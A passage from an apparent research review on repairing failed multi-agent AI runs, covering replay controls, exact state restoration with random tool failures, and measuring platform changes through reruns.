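How often a model agreed with other models was a poor guide to how well it repaired failures. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models, the highest rate of any model, but it came eighth at repairing failures. Diagnosing failures well afterwards also didn't guarantee good supervision during the run. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs added 45.2 points when it had read the whole failed run, but only 30.6 when it watched the run unfold and could replace one action.

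The control matters because agents often succeed on a second attempt. *MASIF* (2026) tested groups of agents in seven configurations. In one, replaying the original step rescued 42.1% of failed runs, and a repair gave no clear further benefit. In four others, the repair clearly helped. Without the control, a researcher could have credited the repair with successes that were due to luck.

Restoring the exact state is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. After they restored these states, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the random number sequence.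 Once the researchers saved that too, every continuation matched the original run. The final result was the same in every case, so the mismatch might not matter to someone who cares only about success or failure.

For a group, the software would also have to restore every agent's context, the shared files and any messages in transit, which requires the kind of consistent snapshot described earlier. Hosted language models may answer the same prompt differently, so researchers would need to compare success rates over many continuations instead of looking for an exact match.

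Researchers can apply the same test to a rule or a link between agents, which makes more sense when no agent is at fault. Paliskara and colleagues did something similar when they reran failed group orders. Opus 5 agents honoured the overlooked request in 45.5% of unchanged reruns and in 73.1% of reruns where the software made the agent read its messages before ordering. The difference of 27.6 percentage points estimates how much that platform change helps, without anyone having to decide which agent was to blame.
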